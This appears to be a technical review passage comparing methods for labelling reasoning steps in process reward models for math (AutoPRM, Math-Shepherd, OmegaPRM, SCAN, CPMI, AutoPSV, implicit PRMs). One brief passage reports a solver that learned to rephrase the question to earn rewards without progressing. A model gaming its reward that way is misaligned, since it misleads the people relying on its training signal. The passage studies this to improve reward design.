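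To answer a new problem, the system multiplies the solver's probability for a sub-answer by the verifier's score. Suppose the solver gives "4 × 12 = 50" a probability of 0.30 and "4 × 12 = 48" a probability of 0.20, while the verifier scores them 0.05 and 0.95. The products are 0.015 and 0.19, so the correct line ranks higher even though the solver gave it a lower probability.

The system uses beam search, which keeps *k* partial solutions, samples *m* continuations of each, and retains the best *k* of the *mk* results. Chen and colleagues used a beam width of eight. If every candidate scores below a threshold at some step, the system gives no answer.

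Abstention makes sense for a tutor or other system where a wrong answer is worse than none, but the AutoPRM paper reports no results for it. Uesato and colleagues tested it with a threshold on the score of the whole solution. Skipping the lowest-scoring 30% of problems cut final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7%, and skipping 50% cut it to 1.5%. AutoPRM's threshold may be harder to set because a sentence's probability is the product of its word probabilities, so a long correct sub-answer can score lower than a short wrong one. The AutoPRM paper does not mention a correction for length.

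### How finely to split

Some subquestions from worked solutions are redundant, so the decomposer's prompt includes a granularity setting between 0 and 1. At 1 the model generates every subquestion, and at 0 it writes one ordinary chain of reasoning. To train the model on values in between, Chen and colleagues delete subquestions from training examples and record the share that remains. They choose what to keep by pattern matching. For GSM8K, they keep a sub-answer if it introduces a new entity or number.

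The rule would delete the four subquestions that only copy numbers from the seven-part split of the baker problem, provided it treats the problem's text as already known. The setting for this example would be 3/7, or about 0.43. The rule might also delete a step that the solution needs. If 36 rolls had burnt, for example, the remaining 12 would look like a repeat of the 12 rolls on each tray.

On GSM8K, finer splits were generally more accurate, but 0.8 did better than 1. At 0.8, a problem with five subquestions loses one. Chen and colleagues do not test why. A likely explanation is that coarse splits put several calculations into one sub-answer, where the verifier can't separate them, while the last few subquestions add little information and more chances for error. The solver became more certain of its text as the splits got finer, so its certainty was a poor guide to the best setting.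 Chen and colleagues used 0.8 for all three datasets but report this comparison only for GSM8K. The best value may well differ on other datasets, since it depends on how much each sentence of the worked solutions contains.

### What produced the gains

AutoPRM solved 59.3% of GSM8K and 13.2% of MATH, compared with 56.1% and 10.5% for the solver trained with human step labels. On StrategyQA, AutoPRM scored 66.3% and the baseline scored 65.1%. Annotators for the baseline marked first errors, as Uesato and colleagues' annotators did. Chen and colleagues say they collected about as much human feedback as the verifier's generated data, but they don't report the number of labels or how often annotators agreed.

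Part of the difference comes from the decoding methods. In the table below, greedy decoding means the solver writes a single solution, always choosing the most probable next word.

| Supervision | Decoding | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 51.9% | 6.9% |
| Human step labels | Greedy | 51.3% | 7.4% |
| AutoPRM | Greedy | 52.8% | 10.4% |
| Human step labels | Beam search on verifier scores | 56.1% | 10.5% |
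| AutoPRM | Beam search on verifier scores | 58.2% | 11.9% |
| AutoPRM | Beam search on solver probability × verifier score | 58.9% | 12.7% |
| AutoPRM | The same, with the next subquestion shown | 59.3% | 13.2% |

AutoPRM leads by 1.5 points on GSM8K when both solvers decode greedily and by 2.1 points when both use the same beam search. The rest of its 3.2-point lead comes from decoding refinements that the baseline did not use. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference on 1,319 problems is about 1.9 points, so the greedy lead could easily be chance and the full lead is suggestive but not conclusive. On MATH, AutoPRM's lead is larger with greedy decoding (3.0 points) than with the shared beam search (1.4 points).

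Even a real lead would not show that the generated labels are better than human ones, because AutoPRM also trains on subquestions, which the published methods behind the baseline do not use. After supervised training alone, before the generated labels had any influence, AutoPRM's solver answered 71.2% of the GSM8K subquestions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the human-label baseline. Expert iteration against the verifier then raised AutoPRM's score only to 72.0%, and on MATH from 14.5% to 14.7%. This suggests that the solver learned nearly everything from imitating worked solutions split into questions and answers.

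The verifier seems to have been more useful at test time. Beam search guided by its scores raised AutoPRM's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.8% to 58.2%. Some of that gain may come from trying more candidates, and the paper does not include a beam search without the verifier. AutoPRM's advantage over majority voting did grow with the number of subquestions in a problem.

The paper's largest gain is also the hardest to interpret. AutoPRM reached 70.8% on GSM8K using the training data of MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on rewritten problems. This was 4.4 points above MetaMath, but some of the gain may come from search, since AutoPRM used a beam of eight and MetaMath decoded greedily.

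### What the pipeline took from people and from GPT-3.5

Chen and colleagues write that their approach requires neither "external large models, or additional human efforts". The claim about external models is wrong for training, because GPT-3.5 wrote the seed subquestions, though the finished system runs without GPT-3.5. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) also object in *SPARE* that AutoPRM's helper model learned from a more capable one.

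GPT-3.5 may have written some of the reference results as well as the subquestions. In one appendix prompt, which has competition-style examples, GPT-3.5 gets only the final answer and has to write both the subquestions and their solutions. In the StrategyQA prompt, it gets a list of facts and has to build the argument before breaking it up. If Chen and colleagues took reference results from these outputs, checking the solver against them compares it with GPT-3.5 rather than with a person, and GPT-3.5's intermediate results can be wrong even when its final answer is right. The main text describes only the method based on sentences from worked solutions, so it is unclear how many reference results, if any, came from GPT-3.5.

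AutoPRM required no "additional" human effort only in the sense that nobody had to label steps and the worked solutions already existed. But people had written those solutions, and Uesato and colleagues classify imitating such solutions as a form of process supervision. By their count, it uses hundreds of tokens of human text per problem, compared with one to four for a final answer. In a field without worked solutions, the pipeline described in the main text could not start. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that a learned verifier can add detail to a training target but does not change where the target came from.

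The teacher is easier to replace than the worked solutions. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also turn worked solutions into subquestions with known answers, and use them to train a 4-billion-parameter solver by reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 44.2% when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the subquestions, 43.0% when another 4-billion-parameter model wrote them, and 40.3% with ordinary training on final answers. Both models worked from a reference solution, so neither had to solve the problem. A developer today could probably do without GPT-3.5 or its equivalent and lose only a little accuracy.

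### Whether high step scores lead to correct answers

AutoPRM's labels record whether one sub-answer matches its reference, so the verifier's scores do not estimate the chance of reaching the correct final answer. The AutoPRM paper nevertheless states that a solver that maximises its step scores also maximises the verifier's estimate of that chance. Uesato and colleagues had written nearly the same sentence about ORMs, where it holds because their ORM's label at every step records whether the whole solution ended correctly. For their PRM, they say only that the solver maximises the estimated probability that the steps so far are correct.

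A weaker guarantee holds on the training problems. If all of a solution's sub-answers match the reference results, the solution must end correctly, because the last subquestion's reference result is the final answer. This guarantee doesn't extend to new problems, because the decomposer may write a split like the one that omitted the burnt rolls.

Choosing the highest-scoring step each time can also miss the best complete solution. Suppose candidate A for the first step has a 95% chance of being right and candidate B has a 90% chance, but the next step succeeds 60% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The chance of getting both steps right is 57% with A and 81% with B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial solutions, though it can still discard the better one.

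Jiang and colleagues tested rewarding each matching sub-answer separately during training. Average accuracy was 41.9%, lower than the 43.9% they got by using the same subquestions and checking only the final answer. They then rewarded only the correct sub-answers before the first error, so the labels 1, 1, 0, 1 became 1, 1, 0, 0. This raised average accuracy to 44.2%. The rule changes the flawed baker solution's labels from 0, 1, 1 to 0, 0, 0, the same labels an annotator would give by marking everything after the first error wrong.

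This rule is probably worth adopting for anyone who labels by matching, since it needs no further data or computation. However, one ambiguous subquestion blocks the credit for everything after it. The rule also gained just 0.3 points over checking only the final answer, so most of the improvement over ordinary training came from giving the solver subquestions, much as in AutoPRM.

### What later work kept and dropped

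Jiang and colleagues kept the worked solutions and the matching but dropped the learned verifier. Their solver is given all the subquestions at once in half of its training attempts, which extends context-guided decoding, and only the original problem in the other half. It needs no decomposer at test time. Average accuracy rose with the number of subquestions, from 41.8% with two to 42.8% with three and 44.2% with four, counting the original problem as the last subquestion. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) takes a similar approach to geometry, where a program checks each sub-goal against a known value and the reward increases with the share of sub-goals the model gets right.

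Other methods dropped the matching. *SAPO* (2026) keeps the loop in which a small solver and its verifier improve each other, but gets its step labels by completing the solution several times from a given step. The granularity setting has not become standard either. In Amjith's visual system, for example, the model decides how many subquestions to ask.

Rizvi and colleagues kept the worked solutions and replaced exact matching with a model that compares the solver's steps with them. For each step, the model writes out which parts of the worked solution are relevant, then labels the step right or wrong. Given "50 − 6 = 42", it could detect that the worked solution subtracts from 48. About 20% of the steps they labelled by hand had to be compared with more than one other step, which one-to-one matching cannot do. The generated labels agreed with the hand labels 87.5% of the time on GSM8K and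 76.2% on MATH, though the samples were only 30 and 56 solutions.

The method uses a single model and no teacher, but people still have to write examples of evaluated steps, 56 of them for MATH. The model is usually right when it marks a step wrong, but it also accepts many bad steps. A 3-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels had the same weakness. On the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, it accepted 89.2% of the flawless solutions but found the first error in only 16.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 score of 27.1. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K scored 62.6. The smaller verifier had about a sixth as many training examples, so label quality accounts for only part of the gap.

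## Labelling steps by finishing the solution many times

AutoPRM's labels depend on worked solutions, but many problem sets provide only a final answer. To label a step using only the final answer, one gives a model the solution up to and including that step, has it finish the solution several times and counts how often it reaches the reference answer. Each continuation is called a rollout, and the model that writes it is called the completer.

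### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The idea comes from game-playing programs that judge a position by playing it out many times. The method works as follows:

1. A solver writes a solution to a problem with a known final answer.
2. For each step *i*, the completer reads the problem and the solution through step *i*, then writes *N* rollouts.
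3. A program compares each rollout's final answer *a*ⱼ with the reference answer *r*.
4. The results give step *i* its label, and a PRM trains on the labels.

There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

hard label = 1 if *a*ⱼ = *r* for at least one rollout, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of rollouts with *a*ⱼ = *r*) / *N*

Suppose the baker solution begins "4 × 12 = 48 rolls" and six of eight rollouts end at 84 dollars. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75. If the solution instead begins "4 × 12 = 50 rolls", most rollouts will continue to 44 rolls and 88 dollars. But if just one of the eight corrects the mistake and ends at 84, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is still 1.

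Math-Shepherd used hard labels because the PRM then only has to predict one of two marker words, which requires no change to ordinary language-model training. The researchers sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of their 7B and 13B solvers and removed duplicates. LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, generated eight rollouts per step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts, and therefore far more computation than generating the solution.

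The Math-Shepherd researchers checked the labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had marked by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which the researchers attribute to wrong steps from which a rollout still reached the right answer. Soft labels moved closer to the hand labels with more rollouts, but verifiers trained on either kind performed about equally well. With a 13-billion-parameter completer, labels from rollouts agreed with the hand labels 85.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for labels made by matching numbers against a worked solution.

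The 86% is only a rough guide to the quality of the training data. The sample was small, the problems were easy, and the completer was ten times the size of the one that made the actual labels. Labels also got worse when the completer hadn't been trained on the tested questions, so a completer may do worse on new problems.

### What the first rollout labels achieved

The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer from 256 samples. The MATH figures are for 500 problems.

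| Solver | Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | Majority vote | 88.0% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA2-70B | ORM | 91.8% | 40.4% |
| LLaMA2-70B | PRM on rollout labels | 93.2% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-67B | Majority vote | 88.2% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-67B | ORM | 92.6% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | PRM on rollout labels | 93.3% | 47.0% |

The ORM and the PRM used the same sampled solutions and reference answers, so the PRM's lead suggests that rollouts can extract more information from a final answer than a single right-or-wrong label per solution can. Rollouts also require much more computation.

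Math-Shepherd also used a PRM to reward a Mistral-7B solver after each step during reinforcement learning. The solver's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% when an ORM rewarded whole solutions. Afterwards, the PRM was less useful for choosing among the improved solver's answers. On MATH, it picked a correct answer 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. The paper suggests that the PRM may no longer have been good enough to judge the improved solver's work.

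By 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model the same size as that solver, had surpassed these results, scoring 95.6% on GSM8K and 83.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and no verifier. But the labelling method has lasted, and most later work on generated step labels either uses rollouts or tries to fix their flaws.

### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Rolling out from every step is wasteful if training needs only the location of the first mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which finds that location by binary search. It starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and generates rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the search continues in the second half. If none does, it moves to the first half.

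Take a 16-step solution whose first mistake is in step 7, and assume for now that rollouts succeed only before the mistake:

1. Rollouts from the end of step 8 all fail, so the mistake is in steps 1 to 8.
2. Some rollouts from step 4 succeed, which leaves steps 5 to 8.
3. Some rollouts from step 6 succeed, which leaves steps 7 and 8.
4. Rollouts from step 7 all fail, so step 7 is the first mistake.

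With eight rollouts per tested step, the search uses 32 rollouts, a quarter of the 128 needed to label all 16 steps. A simpler method is to test the steps in order and stop at the first one from which every rollout fails. That would take 56 rollouts here, and more if the mistake came later.

The search is more fragile than testing every step. If a single rollout from step 8 happens to repair the mistake, the search moves to steps 9 to 16 and never goes back to step 7. Luo and colleagues say their derivation assumes rollouts make no such errors.

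Their second saving comes from keeping the rollouts. Each one is itself a complete solution, so if it ends wrongly, it can be the starting point for another binary search. The stored solutions form a tree, with branches wherever rollouts from the same partial solution diverge. To choose the next one to search, OmegaPRM gives each stored rollout the value

0.5^(1 − *m*) × 0.9^(length / 500),

where *m* is the share of successful rollouts from the same starting point and length is measured in tokens. A failed 500-token rollout gets 0.76 if six of eight rollouts from its starting point succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. The formula therefore favours mistakes that the solver should have been able to avoid, much as Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers convincing wrong solutions. A separate bonus favours parts of the tree that the search has visited less.

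OmegaPRM also cuts solutions without regard to meaning. It aims for about 16 pieces per average solution and stops searching when a piece is shorter than about a sixteenth of the average solution's length. Luo and colleagues argue that cuts at meaningful places may be unnecessary for training a PRM, since many of Math-Shepherd's steps did not make sense on their own either. They did not compare the two kinds of cut directly.

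With the same computing budget, the method produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from rolling out every step. The researchers call this a 75-fold gain in efficiency, but that probably overstates the gain in information because many of the labelled solutions share their opening steps. They trained on a random sample of 1.5 million labels.

Most of the headline gain on MATH, from 51% to 69.4% for a version of Gemini Pro, came from plain majority voting, which reached 67.2% with 64 samples. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, while weighting them by the scores of a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4.

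Unlike in Math-Shepherd, the type of label mattered. PRMs trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for those trained on hard labels.

### The chance of success and the correctness of a step

A rollout label estimates the chance that a particular completer will reach the correct answer from a partial solution. In reinforcement learning, this chance is called the value of the partial solution. It is not a measure of whether the latest step is right, because a capable completer can recover from a mistake and a weak one can fail even after a correct step.

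Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer repairs it in 30% of rollouts. The chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the hard label is "right" 94% of the time. Now suppose a step is right, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the completer solves it in only 5% of rollouts. The chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, so the hard label is "wrong" 66% of the time.

| Rollouts per step | Wrong step, repaired 30% of the time: chance of the label "right" | Right step, completed 5% of the time: chance of the label "wrong" |
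|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 81% |
| 8 | 94% | 66% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 44% |
| 32 | Nearly 100% | 19% |

Using more rollouts means that fewer correct steps get labelled bad, but more wrong steps get labelled good. On easy problems the completer seldom fails after a correct step, so extra rollouts mainly increase the number of wrong steps labelled good. That would explain why agreement fell in Math-Shepherd's check on GSM8K.

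Soft labels don't solve the problem. With enough rollouts, the wrong step in this example gets 0.30 and the right step gets 0.05, so the wrong step ranks higher. More rollouts only make these two estimates more precise.

The flawed baker solution shows a different failure. After "4 × 12 = 50, 50 − 6 = 42", only one easy multiplication remains, and nearly every rollout will end at 84. The second step therefore scores high under both kinds of label, even though it contains a mistake.

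This happens more often with newer completers. In *Athena*, a separate group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason at length. It recovered from wrong steps so often that more than 98% of steps received the label "right". A verifier can learn almost nothing from labels that are nearly all the same. Since today's leading models all reason at length, someone building a rollout labeller now should probably choose an older or smaller completer.

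Luo and colleagues reduce both errors by attempting each problem 32 times and discarding it if every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. However, they still keep a problem that the completer solves only once in 32 attempts.

Judged against human labels, completers still mislabel many steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels from PRM800K. The completers agreed with the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, was among the less accurate at 63.1%. Wang and colleagues found higher agreement on steps from 50 PRM800K problems, at 78.2% for a 7-billion-parameter completer and 83.4% for one with 72 billion. Even these figures are less impressive than they look, because calling every step right would score at least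 76% on PRM800K as a whole, where people marked 76% of steps good and another 12% neutral.

Errors in rollout labels carry over to the verifier trained on them. On *ProcessBench*, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had an average F1 of 28.9, about half that of the one trained on PRM800K. The Math-Shepherd researchers, however, reported that their labels did better than PRM800K for choosing among MATH solutions. They attribute this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a different kind of solver. Rollout labels may also suit that task better. Choosing a solution requires predicting whether its final answer is correct, which is close to what a rollout measures, whereas *ProcessBench* requires finding the first error in the reasoning.

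### Rollouts as a measure of progress

If rollouts measure the chance of success, one response is to use them for that purpose. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards should aim to help a solver reach the answer rather than to mark correctness, because the solver may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps along the way.

They propose to reward a step for the change it makes:

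progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Suppose a guided search can keep only one of two partial solutions. The first solution's latest step lowered its chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and the second's raised its chance from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by chance of success keeps the first solution, even though its latest step lowered that chance, while ranking by progress keeps the second. Setlur and colleagues add the two measures, with a weight on progress, so that the search keeps promising solutions but also explores improving ones.

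One method measures progress with a separate model, called the prover. In reinforcement learning, adding the solver's own progress to the reward gives the same training update as rewarding the final answer alone, because the standard algorithm already computes that progress. A very weak prover fails wherever it starts in the solution, and a very strong one succeeds wherever it starts, so a single step barely changes either one's success rate.

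A simple way to make a stronger prover is to give the solver *K* attempts and count a success if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *K* independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Consider a step that raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.30:

| Attempts | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
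| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The step stands out more with four attempts than with one, but barely stands out with 32. Four attempts also worked best in the search experiments. The same formula gives the chance that a hard label equals 1 with *K* rollouts, so hard labels also lose information when the completer is strong or there are many rollouts.

The prover can be weaker than the solver. For a 27-billion-parameter solver, a 9-billion-parameter prover gave better search results than the solver did as its own prover. Setlur and colleagues report that, across the Gemma models tested on MATH, search with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, the gain over outcome rewards was more than 6%, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. Earlier work with automatic step labels had gained only 1% to 2% over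 ORMs.

This is a good case for using rollouts to make solvers more accurate, but it gives little support for using step scores to catch bad reasoning. In the flawed baker solution, the second mistake, "50 − 6 = 42", might raise the chance of reaching 84 from 0.1 to nearly 1, which would make it the most rewarded of the three steps. The choice of measure also affects what a solver learns. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance of success under a strong prover, instead of progress, the solver learned only to rephrase the question. The strong prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so every rephrasing scored well.

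### Repairing the labels

Some researchers have tried to remove the completer's influence so that rollout labels indicate correctness. Wang and colleagues use two completers of very different strength and keep a step's label only if both give the same label. Their example is a problem about two perfect squares that differ by 133, with a partial solution that wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. The weak completer continues from the mistake and fails, while the strong one corrects the factorization to 19 × 7 and reaches the correct sum, 205. Because the two labels differ, the filter drops the step.

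On the PRM800K sample, the labels that survived the filter agreed with human labels 94.1% of the time, up from 78.2% and 83.4% for the two completers alone. Pairing two weak completers gave only 82.3%, and two strong ones 85.6%, presumably because models of similar strength make similar errors. But with two possible labels per step, the first three percentages imply that the filter discards about 30% of the steps. The weak and strong completers disagree on those steps, and a verifier might have learned a lot from them.

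The team's verifier, which also reads images, was trained on about 5,000 filtered solutions. It reached 75.2% accuracy when choosing among eight answers on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, compared with 75.5% for a verifier trained on 300,000 unfiltered solutions. Labelling the smaller dataset took about 45 times less computation, mainly because it had 60 times fewer solutions. Filtering itself had a smaller effect, raising accuracy from 73.6% to 74.8% in a comparison with 5,000 randomly chosen solutions.

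SCAN needs only one completer. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, first compared rollout labels with the human labels in *ProcessBench*. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from problems that the completer rarely solved. Labels that placed it too late were common where a capable completer could correct mistakes for a while before they piled up. The most reliable labels came from problems that the completer usually solved, so SCAN uses its success rate on the whole problem, *S*, to decide what to trust:

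1. The model attempts each problem 64 or 128 times, which gives *S*.
2. On problems with a high *S*, SCAN accepts solutions with the right final answer as entirely correct, without any rollouts.
3. It writes rollouts only for wrong solutions to such problems, and stops at the first step from which all eight fail.
4. The two steps just before that point get the soft label min(*c* / *S*, 1), where *c* is the share of successful rollouts. Earlier steps get 1.

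If the completer solves a problem 80% of the time but succeeds in only 40% of rollouts from a step, the step's label is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Dividing by *S*, the completer's success rate on the whole problem, partly corrects for its ability, and the soft labels allow for an error that began a step or two earlier.

On *ProcessBench*, this reduced the share of mislabelled solutions from 56.2% to 19.1% for one completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for another. A PRM trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 56.8, and adding labels from two larger models raised this to 59.1. The abstract reports an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, which doesn't measure the effect of cleaning the labels because 19.9 is the score of the untrained model when prompted to find errors.

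SCAN never checks solutions that reach the right answer, so it cannot detect wrong steps in them, a limit Ding and colleagues acknowledge. In a sample of 60 errors, their verifier caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. SCAN also depends on correct reference answers. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers added a set of synthetic problems, many of which they suspect were unsolvable or had wrong answers.

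In January 2026, Xie and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter language model to look for the repairs directly. The model checks each successful rollout, which is counted as a failure if a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. In the baker problem, a rollout that continues "wait, 4 × 12 is 48" would no longer support "4 × 12 = 50". This check cannot fix the label of a correct step from which the completer failed to reach the right answer, so the method adds a second stage. The PRM is trained on the labels and then scores every step. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. The PRM is then trained again, and the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 in successive rounds.

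Average F1 on *ProcessBench* rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the judge and 57.4 with retraining. The retraining stage is harder to justify than this result suggests, because it gives the PRM precedence over the label on the grounds that few errors remain after the first stage. Even with the judge, the labels agreed with human ones on only 67% to 69% of steps. The gain was also smaller when the verifiers were used to choose among eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter solver. The final verifier averaged 75.9%, compared with 75.8% for majority voting. The verifier trained on plain rollout labels scored 71.5%, slightly worse than taking a single answer.

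The table compares four PRMs, all based on 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. The last two columns are for the *ProcessBench* problems from OlympiadBench.

| Source of labels | Average F1 | First errors found | Flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| SCAN, Ding and colleagues | 59.1 | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Judge and retraining, Xie and colleagues | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |
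| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

On average, the repaired labels do as well as PRM800K. Their advantage comes from easier problems, particularly GSM8K, where the two methods score 80.9 and 77.9 and PRM800K scores 68.2. On the olympiad problems, both repaired verifiers reject many more flawless solutions than the one trained on human labels. The completer's limits may explain this, since rollouts most often mark correct steps wrong on hard problems, and SCAN avoids the hardest problems altogether. For difficult mathematics, human labels still seem safer than the averages suggest. Consensus filtering, used by the Qwen team, keeps only labels that a stronger teacher confirms. It scores higher than all four but brings back the dependence on a teacher.

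### Replacing rollouts with likelihoods

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a final answer that it has not written. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use this to avoid rollouts. Their method, CPMI, measures how much a step raises the probability of the reference answer compared with wrong answers. For problem *q*, step *s*, reference answer *r* and wrong answers *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, the score is

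[log *P*(*r* | *q*, *s*) − log *P*(*r* | *q*)] − average over *w* of [log *P*(*w* | *q*, *s*) − log *P*(*w* | *q*)].

Suppose the step "48 − 6 = 42 rolls" raises the model's probability for 84 dollars from 0.20 to 0.60 and lowers its probability for 88 dollars from 0.10 to 0.05. The score is then log 3 + log 2, or about 1.79. A step that only restates the problem changes neither probability much and scores about zero. As printed, the formula leaves out the earlier steps of the solution.

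Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers per problem, mostly ones the model produces, and average the score over four wordings of the prompt. They then rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and use them as soft labels. A PRM trained only on changes in the correct answer's probability ranked a right step above a wrong one 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A PRM trained with the full formula, which also uses the wrong answers, did so 76.5% of the time.

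Compared with eight rollouts per step, CPMI reduced labelling time by 84% and the number of generated tokens by 98%. The verifier trained on CPMI labels had an average F1 of 34.6 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 27.7 for the one trained on rollout labels from the same model. The two verifiers ranked steps almost equally well (76.5% and 75.9%), so some of the F1 gain may come from the threshold each one uses to separate right steps from wrong ones. CPMI's scores are noisy for the first step, when the answer is still far away. Using rollouts for that step and likelihoods for the rest raised F1 to 36.8 and still saved 70% of the labelling time. Progress labels in the style of Setlur and colleagues scored 36.6 but took longer to produce than ordinary rollout labels.

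All of these scores are well below SCAN's and the noise-aware method's, although the verifier had only 4 billion parameters and the training data were different. CPMI produces labels with less computation, but they still measure the same thing. It still needs the reference answer, and "50 − 6 = 42" would probably earn a high score because it makes 84 dollars more likely.

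## Getting step judgments from final-answer labels alone

Training an ORM takes far less computation than rolling out from every step, because each solution needs only one label. The difficulty is getting step scores out of a verifier that has only seen labels for whole solutions. (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does without even those labels.)

The flawed baker solution shows the risk. Its final answer is correct, so the outcome label counts it as a mistake when a verifier rejects the solution for "4 × 12 = 50". Lightman and colleagues found that reward models trained on outcome labels did worse than those trained on step labels, but such lucky answers explain only part of the gap. When they labeled whole solutions with their large PRM instead of an answer check, small reward models trained on those labels did noticeably better, but still worse than those trained on step labels.

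### Looking for drops in confidence

*AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou et al., 2024) first trains a verifier to predict from each partial solution whether the complete solution reached the correct answer. Each partial solution gets the label of the complete solution, and training minimises the squared difference between the verifier's score and that label. If 30% of the training solutions that start in a similar way end correctly, the best score for that start is 0.3. The score estimates the chance of success, as a soft rollout label does, but the verifier learns it from many different solutions instead of from many completions of the same partial solution.

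Let *f*ₜ be the score after step *t*. AutoPSV computes the relative change

(*f*ₜ₊₁ − *f*ₜ) / *f*ₜ

and, if the score falls by half or more, marks an error there and treats everything afterwards as wrong. A fall from 0.80 to 0.30 is a change of −0.625 and counts as an error. A fall from 0.80 to 0.50 is only −0.375 and does not. A slow decline can escape altogether, since the scores 0.80, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.14 never halve in one step.

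Most solutions that begin "4 × 12 = 50" will end at the wrong answer, 88 dollars, so the verifier might give that line 0.10. After "50 − 6 = 42", the score could jump to 0.95. Because the score never falls from one line to the next, AutoPSV accepts all three lines. Also scoring the question before any steps would expose the first mistake, since the score might then drop from 0.80 to 0.10, but the published formula starts from the score after step 1. As printed, the formula also labels the step before the drop, which is probably a notation error that an implementation would need to correct.

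Lu and colleagues tested how well the drops detect arithmetic errors, meaning equations whose two sides differ. With the threshold at −0.5, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.90. At −0.9, precision rose to 0.94 and recall fell to 0.80. The results are good, but a calculator could find the same errors, and the test does not cover faulty logic.

The labels take very little compute to produce because the verifier reads each solution only once. Labelling a MATH solution took about 273 tokens, compared with 21,626 for rollouts. Lu and colleagues then trained the verifier further on its own step labels. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points for three solvers when the verifier chose among five answers to GSM8K problems. A new verifier trained only on the generated labels did slightly worse than the outcome verifier that had produced them. One would expect small gains, since the step labels contain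 no information that the outcome verifier lacked. The method was more useful for problems without reference answers. Labelling solutions to 7,000 such problems written by a language model added another 1.6 to 2.1 points.

### Turning one score into token rewards

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from the form of the reward model itself. They define a solution's score by comparing two language models, the one in training, π, and a frozen reference model, π_ref:

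*r*(*y*) = *β* log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)]

Here *y* is the solution and *β* sets the scale. The score *r* is positive if the trained model assigns the solution a higher probability than the reference model does. One way to train the model is to treat 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*)) as the predicted probability that the final answer is right and fit this prediction to the outcome labels.

Since a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm turns the score into a sum:

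*r*(*y*) = Σᵢ *β* log [π(*y*ᵢ | earlier text) / π_ref(*y*ᵢ | earlier text)]

Each term is one token's reward, and adding the terms for a step's tokens gives the step's reward. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM, because ordinary ORM training produces it without any step labels. Take *β* = 1 and suppose the two models assign these probabilities to the lines of the flawed baker solution:

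| Line | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 50 − 6 = 42 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | +1.39 |
| 42 × 2 = 84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole solution | | | 2 | +0.69 |

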